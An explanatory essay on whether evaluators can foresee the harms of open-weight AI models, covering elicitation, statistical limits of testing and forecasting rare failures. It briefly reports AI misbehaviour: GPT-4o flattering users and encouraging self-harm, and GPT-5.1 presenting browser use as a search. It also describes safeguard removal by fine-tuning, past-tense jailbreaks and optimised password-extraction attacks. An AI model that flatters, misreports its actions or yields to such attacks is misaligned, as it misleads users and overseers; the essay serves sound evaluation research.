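# Can Evaluators Anticipate the Novel Harms of Open-Weight AI Models?

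## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and the public can use it only through the developer's app or programming interface. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed. Most of the capable open-weight models come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples. These models trail the best closed models by some months.

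Researchers can study the internals of an open-weight model, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to somebody else's server, but criminals can download it too. In July 2026 Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and over a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the letter. Anthropic did not sign it, but issued a statement supporting open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". To apply that condition, someone must be able to tell before release whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

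### What a downloader gets

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the examples, and the weights then hold what the model has learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that experts from more than 30 countries advised on, defines weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of the network. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying its weights costs next to nothing. Developers who publish weights usually keep the training data and code to themselves, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than "open source" for most of these models.

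Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data or tasks. A clinic might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and speakers of a minority language might fine-tune it to handle their language better. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough to do so, and that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken the safeguards by accident. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation.

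Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, a memory or a way of dividing up work, without changing its weights. A model that is poor at arithmetic becomes good at it once the scaffolding includes a calculator.

Evaluators, the people who test a model to judge its risks, use both techniques along with careful prompting. This effort to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. It matters because a test result depends on both the model and the effort put into testing it. A low score on a test of hacking skill may mean that the model cannot hack, or that the tester did not try very hard. Ordinary tests, in which the evaluator types in a request and reads the answer, therefore give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, as Tse and colleagues point out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case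 assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning, because users are free to attempt it.

### Why nobody can take a release back

After launch, the developer of a closed model can still update the safety filters, cut off a user's access, watch for patterns of abuse, or shut the whole system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A developer who publishes the weights gives up all of these controls at once.

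Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If a similar fault were found in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but they would not have to. Hosting sites can delete a file, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will still find a saved copy. Users can also leave out any filters that the developer ships with the weights.

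The contrast is not absolute, because withdrawing a closed model does not help the people it has already hurt, and thieves could copy closed weights too, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. But a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, whereas opening it is irreversible. An evaluator who overlooks a danger in a closed model will therefore often get a second chance to deal with it. An oversight in an open-weight model is permanent, which is why it matters whether evaluators can anticipate harms before release.

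### Marks's question

In November 2023 the AI safety researcher Sam Marks posted *Thoughts on open source AI* on the forum LessWrong. He suggested that developers should be free to publish a model once evaluators had worked out what harms it would enable and society had prepared for them. This depends on evaluators being able to "anticipate and measure all of the novel harms", and Marks was not confident that they would be. He gave this doubt as the main reason he endorsed his own post only about 50%. He also said he had thought about the subject for about fifteen hours and had not consulted an expert. His reasons for doubt are worth examining one at a time.

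One of Marks's points was that users vastly outnumber evaluators and have tools about as good. Marks imagined an open-weight model, camelidAI, and a stronger closed model, GPT-SoTA (for "state of the art"). The evaluators could ask GPT-SoTA for a long list of harmful plans and then fine-tune camelidAI to carry out the steps. After release, millions of users could do the same, and their search would be far larger than the evaluators'.

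The other was that the world may change after release. For example, camelidAI might be harmless when combined with GPT-SoTA but dangerous when combined with GPT-SoTA's successor, released a few months later. Evaluators cannot test a combination with a system that does not exist yet. Tse and colleagues make the broader point that changes in the environment where people use a model can greatly alter its risks even if its capabilities stay the same.

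These two worries are independent. Even if nothing changed after release, users would still have more chances than evaluators to come across a danger already in the weights. Evaluators also couldn't test against next year's technology, even if they outnumbered users. Hiring more testers therefore helps with undiscovered dangers but does little about dangers that don't exist yet.

One commenter on Marks's post thought the range of possible harms was so vast that nobody could ever establish the absence of novel ones, even for a closed model. Another replied to similar doubts that researchers were learning how much fine-tuning and scaffolding typically improve a model, and could leave a safety margin accordingly. They may both be right, since a margin protects against a model that turns out to be stronger than the tests indicated but offers much less protection against a harm nobody anticipated.

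### Two senses of "novel harm"

Marks seems to have used "novel" for harm that would not have happened without a model's release, given what was already available, judging by a footnote on Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. Participants in a hackathon had used a version of Llama 2, fine-tuned on virology data, to get instructions for obtaining and releasing the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. Marks doubted that this harm was novel, because nobody knew how much worse the participants would have done with the internet alone. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of added harm "marginal risk". Wallace and colleagues (2025) call it "differential harm" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss.

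When paired with "anticipate", however, "novel" can also mean unforeseen, describing a kind of harm that nobody responsible for the release had thought to test for.

Two variations on the influenza case show that whether a release adds to a harm is a separate question from whether the developer foresaw it. Suppose a developer tests its model for help with viruses, finds that it helps a novice far more than a web search would, and releases it anyway. If somebody then uses the model to make a pathogen, the release has added a harm that the developer foresaw. Now suppose the developer never considered viruses, and a user gets instructions from the model that a search engine would have provided just as well. The developer did not foresee the resulting harm, but the release did not add to it.

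Evidence about one is therefore poor evidence about the other. Researchers can measure added harm with an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, say, only the internet. Developers also compare a new model with those already available. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), the developer Thinking Machines describes its own comparison. Before publishing its models Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. The outside testers examined general misuse, conversations with vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. Even the fine-tuned versions performed only about as well on dangerous tasks as existing open-weight models, and Thinking Machines concluded that the release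 was unlikely to add material risk.

This is a sensible way to look for added harm in the categories tested, but it gives little information about harms outside them. The conclusion also depends on the baseline. If every developer compares its model with the open-weight models already available, each release may seem to add little harm while the total keeps growing. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem about marginal risk in general. The most worrying outcome is a harm that the release makes possible and that nobody was looking for.

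### Three senses of "anticipate"

"Anticipate" is also ambiguous. It can mean naming a kind of harm in advance, measuring whether the model is capable of causing it, or forecasting how often or when it will happen. An evaluator can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others.

Evaluators name possible harms through threat modelling (working out step by step how someone could use a model to cause harm), consulting experts and compiling catalogues. The largest catalogue that Zhang mentions, MIT's AI Risk Repository, holds more than 1,700 risks. Hardly any harm will be wholly new compared with a list that long, but a harm can be covered by a term too broad to test. "Cyberattack", for example, covers almost every future hacking incident but gives a tester no idea what to try. Naming should count as a success only if the description was specific enough to build a test on and the people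 responsible for the release had it in front of them. The evidence would be a document that predates the harm, such as the model card in which a developer describes a model and its tests. If no such document describes the harm, naming has failed, even if an academic had written about it elsewhere.

**Measuring.** Evaluators succeed at this task if later users, even with fine-tuning and scaffolding, get no more out of the weights than the tests did. They fail if the weights turn out to do something the tests had ruled out. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". One successful demonstration proves that a model can do something, but a cleverer attempt might still work after any number of failures. A model may also change in ways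 that the usual tests do not detect. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. On standard benchmarks, they still scored much like more reliable models. The benchmarks missed the problem even though unsafe medical advice was already a known danger.

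**Forecasting.** A proper forecast states a probability and a date. An evaluator might put the chance that criminals will use a certain model in a major attack within a year at 20%. A single forecast proves very little, whether or not the attack happens, but over many forecasts, events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. Checking this also requires counting the harms, which is hard when nobody can see where copies of the model are running.

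Forecasting gets the least direct attention of the three. Risk analysis is supposed to establish how likely and how severe a harm is, but Zhang describes the dominant method as testing capabilities, so likelihood has to be inferred. Wallace and colleagues compare the capabilities of gpt-oss with those of existing models, and leave the overall level of risk to a wider process that also considers threat models and safeguards. They are right to be cautious, because the likelihood of a harm depends on how many people attempt it as well as on how capable the model is.

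Marks's worry about the number of users applies mainly to naming and measuring, because a larger group will think of more uses and try harder at each. His worry about a changing world also applies to forecasting, because the forecaster has to predict the model's surroundings as well as the model itself.

Evaluators cannot anticipate all novel harms. Bengio and colleagues state that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model will fail, and they give the example of researchers who got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. One missed harm is enough to refute the claim that evaluators can anticipate them all, which no number of successes could confirm. It is more useful to ask which harms evaluators catch, whether they can name, measure or forecast them, and how serious the missed ones are, since missing a new form of spam is much less serious than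 missing a route to a pandemic. A fair answer also needs a comparison with closed models, whose evaluators miss harms too, as the GPT-4o episode showed, but whose developers can still act when that happens.

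## How much does it matter that users outnumber evaluators?

Marks's worry about numbers can be put as a short calculation. Suppose a model has one particular harmful use, and each person who explores the model has the same small probability p of finding it, whatever the others do. One person misses it with probability 1 − p. N people all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody finds it is

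1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a particular harmful use. A team of 50 evaluators then has a 0.05% chance of finding it before release, while a million users have a chance of over 99.99% of finding it afterwards. When each person's chance is small, the group's chance depends almost entirely on the number of people multiplied by the chance per person. Evaluators could therefore in principle make up for their small number, but each would have to be 20,000 times as likely to succeed as a user, which means a 20% chance in this example.

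The gap looks quite different for easier and harder finds.

| Chance that one searcher finds the use | 50 evaluators | 1,000 users | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 10% |

Evaluators will find a harmful use that one person in ten would stumble on, and even a million users will probably miss one that is obscure enough. Between these extremes, when a single searcher's chance of finding a use is between about 1 in 70 and 1 in 1.4 million, the evaluators will probably miss it, but at least one of a million users will probably find it.

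Even if evaluators matched the users' effort, they would miss some harmful uses. Suppose a model has 1,000 harmful uses and evaluators have a 90% chance of finding each one. They will miss about 100. If users search equally hard and independently, they will find about 90 of those.

### Who is really searching?

Most users want help with code or homework and never look for anything harmful, so a million downloads produce far fewer than a million searchers. If only one user in a thousand searches seriously, N falls to 1,000 and the users' chance of finding the 1-in-100,000 use falls to about 1%. An evaluator then needs to be only 20 times as productive as a serious user.

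That is a plausible margin for an expert, because skilled people search selectively. A virologist who tests a model asks about the steps where amateurs get stuck, and can tell whether an answer would work in a laboratory. A layperson might get the same answer without seeing its importance. Evaluators may also know things about the model that users do not.

Users also copy one another. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, and when ten thousand people paste the same one from a forum, their attempts amount to one search. Evaluators can duplicate one another's work too. If all 50 have the same training and use the same checklist, p may be zero for every one of them for a harmful use outside that checklist, and the total stays zero even when p is multiplied by 20,000.

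Users also vary widely in skill. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on ready-made tools such as published jailbreaks. Skilled developers use public software to fine-tune or edit the model on a single powerful machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agent systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer's own team.

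When searchers have different chances of success, the sum of those chances replaces the product of N and p. Suppose the million users include 990 ordinary people who search seriously, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the harmful use, and ten professional teams, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The ordinary searchers add about 0.01 to the sum and the teams add 0.1. The effective number of searchers is therefore about 11,000, measured in ordinary searchers. Their combined chance of finding the harmful use is about 10%, and nearly all of that chance comes from the ten teams. If each of the 50 evaluators were as good as one of those teams, the evaluators' combined chance would be about 40%.

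On these figures the evaluators are ahead, but the figures may overstate their lead. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a paper on software security from the early 2000s, observes that a vendor's paid testers are often much worse at finding flaws than the outsiders who attack the product once it is on sale. The number of motivated attackers can also rise unexpectedly. When the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they put considerable effort into breaking the encryption. A developer estimating the number of attackers beforehand would probably not have counted these students.

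One skilled person who finds a harmful use can be enough to make it available to everyone else. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version, which ordinary users can then download and run even if they couldn't have made the changes themselves. It therefore makes sense to calculate the chance that anybody finds a harmful use, rather than the number of people who do. Copying makes a first discovery less likely, but it also spreads the discovery further once somebody has made it.

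A derivative provides only part of what a threat actor needs, though. Zhang lists six ways in which threat actors differ: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A download can replace much of the technical sophistication and some of the knowledge, but it does not provide a laboratory, a budget or the patience for a project lasting several years. The largest open-weight models are also expensive to run, even if someone else did the fine-tuning. The calculation therefore fits a fraud script or a piece of malware better than a biological weapon, where each new group must repeat much of the work.

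Some users can also help prevent harm. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay defending open development, argues that broad participation could bring in more people with more varied expertise to identify and counter threats, as it has in cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues accept a version of this argument and suggest that such efforts might justify looser capability thresholds over time. But the comparison with cybersecurity is only partly reassuring. When a volunteer reports a flaw in a browser, the maker can send every user a corrected version. With an open-weight model, somebody has to strengthen defences elsewhere instead, for example by improving fraud detection.

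### What happens when software companies add searchers

Many software companies add searchers through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 such programmes on the platform HackerOne. The number of flaws found was proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many finds. Each researcher found a limited number of flaws in any one programme, and each flaw was harder to find than the last. Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers complement one another, because each finds the flaws that their particular skills and habits can reveal and leaves the rest for somebody different.

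If harmful uses of AI models are like this, a small team will miss many of them, however good its members are. But the result is a correlation across programmes, and nobody assigned researchers to programmes at random. A large, famous company may attract more researchers and also have more flaws to find. The data also came from records of rewards, which contain little information about people who searched and found nothing.

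The same study shows that a search can keep producing results for a long time. Most programmes had a burst of discoveries in the first weeks, after which the rate fell roughly as time to the power −0.4, so a programme ten times as old still received reports at about 40% of the earlier rate. The rate fell partly because researchers left for newer programmes where easy finds remained.

Extra searching yielded far less in experiments with machines. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program varied inputs until something breaks. Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing*, ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find known bugs, but finding one more bug in the same time might require doubling the number again. At that rate, users with a 20,000-fold advantage, or about 14 doublings, would find about 14 extra bugs.

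Böhme and Falk's results probably differ from those of the bounty programmes because their machines all ran the same fuzzer, while bounty hunters differ from one another. How the searchers are organised also matters. *UltraFuzz* (2020) describes a system in which each machine requests a new task when it finishes the last, so none sits idle. In the experiments, adding machines sped up the search more than proportionally, which the developers thought might challenge Böhme and Falk's law. Evaluators or an organised group of criminals can divide up their work this way, but a million users who don't know each other cannot.

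Users of an AI model fall between the two cases. They have varied knowledge, like bounty hunters. But Marks imagined them all asking the same closed model for ideas, and the more they do this, the more they will behave like copies of one fuzzer.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compares insiders and outsiders more directly. It draws on over a decade of security reports on two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium (the code on which Google Chrome is based). Insiders filed most of the valid reports on both. Google filed 13,137 of the 25,358 on Chromium, and Mozilla's team filed 4,229 of the 6,066 on Firefox. But the two groups found different kinds of flaws. In Chromium, insiders most often found a program reading or writing outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often found a program using memory it had already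 given up. A developer who relied on staff alone would have had a long but skewed list of flaws.

Only 4% to 12% of the browser flaws were reported by more than one person, depending on the browser and the type of release. This probably understates the overlap, because companies fix many flaws quickly and rarely pay for duplicate reports. Even so, it suggests that one group's discoveries do little to reduce the number of flaws left for another group to find.

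Atefi and colleagues could link very few of the flaws to known attacks, only 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. The exploited flaws tended to be more severe than those that bounty hunters reported, although 55 cases are too few for a firm conclusion. Most flaws that a crowd can find in a browser apparently never hurt anybody. This is partly because the makers fixed the flaws in time, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot count on being able to do.

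Anderson argues that a large number of users can find more bugs than a small team of testers. Dozens of insiders might test a commercial program for months, with access to its source code, before tens of thousands of outsiders try it without that access. Even if each bug is 100 times harder for the outsiders to detect, their combined effort soon far exceeds that of the insiders. But Anderson also gives evidence that the number of users is a poor guide to reliability. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as the rival system GNU/Linux, so on this theory it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable, yet both had about fifty reported security flaws a year. Anderson supposes that Linux had better code to begin with, or more effective testers.

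### What a clean test proves

Suppose the evaluators run 3,000 trials and the model never fails. If its true failure rate were r, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − r)^3000. That chance is about 5% when r is 1 in 1,000, so the evaluators cannot comfortably rule out a failure rate that high. At that rate, the model would fail about a thousand times in a million requests.

Medical researchers call the general version the rule of three. If none of n patients suffers a certain side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who compile evidence on the harms of treatments. The rule works for samples larger than about 30. The limit is a ceiling rather than an estimate, since a perfectly safe drug would also produce no cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating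 safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that drug companies that use the ceiling to classify a side effect can make it look more common than it is.

If one trial is equivalent to one user's search, p must be below about 1 in 20 million to keep the chance that any of a million users finds a given harmful use below 5%. By the rule, a developer relying on testing alone would need about 60 million clean trials to establish that. With 1,000 serious searchers, 60,000 trials would be enough. Software engineers have reached a similar conclusion from experience. Anderson reports that a large, complex system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for an average of 100,000 hours between failures.

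These figures assume that the trials are a random sample of what users will do and that the evaluators would recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. A six-month trial will not reveal a side effect that takes five years to appear. Evaluators of AI models often deliberately attack where they expect weakness instead of sampling at random. Three thousand such attacks are more informative than three thousand ordinary requests, but the rule of three can't be used to calculate how much more. Forecasting how often a known failure will occur is a separate problem that requires different methods.

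### Estimating what nobody has found

The rule of three also requires somebody to have specified the failure beforehand. Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. If evaluators recorded 200 successful attacks on a model, and 30 were the only examples of their kind, the chance that the next successful attack would be of a new kind would be about 15%.

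A release decision requires predicting further ahead than the next attempt, because users will make many more. In the classic case, from the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, having caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. Alternately subtracting and adding these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …) gives an estimate of 75.

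This method works as long as the second search is no larger than the first. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) developed estimators that use n observations to predict the number of new kinds in a further search up to about log n times as large. They also proved that no method can do fundamentally better without extra assumptions. The natural logarithm of 3,000 is about 8, so evaluators with 3,000 observations could look ahead to roughly eight times as much searching, up to a constant factor that depends on how much error they accept. A million observations would extend this to about 14 times, but the users in the opening example search 20,000 times as much as the evaluators. Predicting that far ahead is hard because two models can have the same common failures and very different numbers of rare ones, and a small sample will look the same for both.

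Evaluators can go beyond the limit if they assume that rare kinds follow a regular pattern. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) examines one such assumption, a power law, under which the share of known kinds that have appeared only once determines how fast new kinds will keep appearing. Suppose 10,000 successful attacks fall into 400 kinds, 200 of which have appeared only once. Eriksson's formula then predicts about 3,600 new kinds from a hundred times as much searching. If only 160 have appeared once, it predicts about 2,100. The prediction is sensitive to this count, and it is useless if harmful uses do not follow a power law. The evaluators' sample may be too small to show whether they do.

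Discoveries that arrive together are even harder to forecast. Eriksson imagines that all the animals in a region live in a single cave, so an expedition finds either none of them or all of them. No estimate based on earlier expeditions can help. Anderson describes a similar case in computer security. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for some 20 years, and few outsiders had paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A new way of fine-tuning AI models could similarly make many related harmful uses possible at once.

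Eriksson also separates two questions: how much there is to discover, and how much people will discover in a given period. A program may contain thousands of bugs, of which its users will encounter a few dozen. Marks's question about "all of the novel harms" was closer to the first. A developer deciding whether to publish needs an answer to the second, mainly for severe harms. Species counts do not measure severity, since a new kind of spam and a new kind of weapon each add one to the total.

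### Must evaluators search everything?

All this seems to support the commenter on Marks's post who doubted that anyone could rule out novel harms. The commenter objected to the "boundless scope" of a search that covers every fine-tuned version, every added tool and help from the strongest closed models. The commenter also predicted that the requirement would effectively ban open releases, even of models far behind the frontier.

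The commenter's objection holds against a demand that evaluators rule out every novel harm. But *Thoughts on open source AI* proposes that they look for "significant novel harms", and Marks thought that Llama 2 would probably pass. An upper bound on severe harm would be enough for a release decision, and evaluators may be able to set one without listing every possible use. Tse and colleagues recommend particular attention to bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether a harmful outcome is possible. Suppose every route to an engineered pandemic involves growing a virus in a laboratory, and a model gives a novice no useful help with that, even after fine-tuning. A million novices looking for new routes would then all get stuck at that step, so by testing it, evaluators also cover routes they never thought of.

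The argument does not cover people who can already do that step. A trained virologist does not need help growing a virus and might use the model for something else, so evaluators need a different bottleneck for each tier of actor. Showing that a capable model lacks a particular ability can also be very hard. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Evaluators can clear a much weaker model with more confidence, because it fails at the critical step by a wide margin. But if nobody has identified the bottleneck for a severe harm, or thought of the harm at all, evaluators have no step to test and cannot offset the users' advantage in numbers this way.

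## Can a small test forecast how often a model will fail across millions of uses?

The rule of three only counts failures, so it treats all clean trials alike. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Of two prompts that have produced only refusals, one may be much more likely to fail than the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, measures how likely each prompt in a small test is to fail, then uses the likeliest ones to forecast the worst prompts in a much larger deployment.

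### From ten scores to a forecast

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it will show a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a nerve agent. If 3 of 1,000 answers do so, the probability is about 0.3%.

Define p(n) so that, on average, one query in n has an elicitation probability of at least p(n). This value is the forecast for the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The actual highest value varies by chance, and there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the n queries will reach p(n).

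Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. If S is the share of queries that score above some high value ψ, then a graph of log S against ψ is often close to a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values, gives some reason to expect a straight line. The maxima of many distributions approach one of three shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a straight tail on this graph. The case for the Gumbel shape in particular is weaker. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink during training, then check the fit against data.

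To find a and b, they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test queries, these scores cover the range from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the forecast extends the line to rarer queries. One query in n reaches the score Q(n), so S is 1/n at that point and log S is −log n. Therefore

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints the last line with log n − b in place of log n + b, which does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, who tested the method independently, give the version with the plus sign. Converting the score back into a probability gives

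−log p(n) = C × n^(1/a)

where C is a constant. Since a is negative, −log p(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst query in 100 fails 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. Then −log p, where p is the failure rate, falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The forecast assumes that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

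| Number of queries | −log p | Failure rate of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% (forecast) |

In this example, a is about −5.7 and b is about −15.6. With the printed sign, the formula would give 97% for the worst query in 100, but the measured figure was 0.1%.

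Evaluators can also read the same line in the other direction to forecast how common bad queries will be. In this example, about one query in 51,000 would fail at least 10% of the time, and about one in 47 million would fail at least half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that a behaviour will appear at least once when people send n queries and get one answer to each. That chance can be high even if no single query fails often, because many small probabilities add up.

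### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues randomly divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They tried the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

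The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

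The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous because they give developers false confidence. Even a perfect estimate of p(n) would be below the actual worst query about 63% of the time, so a rate of 34% means the method evidently tends to overestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of this bias to how the line is fitted. When the true tail is straight, the fitted line tends to be too steep, which makes the forecast too high.

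In most of these experiments, the "failure" was one fixed sentence containing a key fact about the substance. Calculating its probability takes little compute, but the model could reveal the same fact in many other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling hundreds of answers to a query and searching them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had failed more than half the time but at least one deployment query did, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time.

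The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, where the researchers varied the instructions given to the model beforehand. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an option on a questionnaire is very different from taking the action.

All of these models date from 2024, and the experiments covered single replies, not agents that work for hours with tools. The largest deployment in the worst-query tests was 900 times the size of the smallest test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to millions of real queries, but nobody has checked this because finding the true answer would take too much compute.

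### Tests on open-weight models

Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts based on 44 test prompts were too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast.

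This is a harsh test, since 44 prompts is less than half of the smallest set that Jones and colleagues used, and the range describes each model at its worst. But larger tests did not eliminate the error. With a similar score on the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 and 25,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two ways the forecast can go badly wrong. The tail may bend beyond the range of the test, or the test may lack the rare kind of prompt that matters most. They demonstrate the second problem with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast line described only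 the milder prompts.

They propose fine-tuning the model itself until its failures follow the line. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. The method might suit a closed model, but users could undo it in an open-weight model by fine-tuning the model again.

Other work reduces the number of samples needed to measure elicitation probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once when sampled randomly 10,000 times per request. To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They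 then weight each answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's, so answers that the alteration made more common count for less. This gives estimates as good as those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

They also used the estimates to predict the worst case among requests outside the test, with good results. But the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests. Forecasting the worst of a million unfamiliar requests would be much harder.

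### Four assumptions

Even a perfectly straight tail is useful for forecasting real failures only if evaluators have named the behaviour, the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, users do not adapt to the model, and the model does not change.

Evaluators must decide what counts as a failure before they can measure its elicitation probability. This applies equally to open and closed models, and unseen-species estimates are of only limited help with failures nobody has named. A developer with records of real conversations can do somewhat better. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers removed the last reply from past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write a replacement, and searched the results for misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, an automated search found that GPT-5.1 was using a web browser as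 a calculator while presenting this as a search. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI identified in the releases it studied.

One condition for such a forecast is that the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. Jones and colleagues met this condition by drawing both from the same generator, and OpenAI came close by using recent conversations. OpenAI's estimates for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were around a factor of ten. Its method cannot measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

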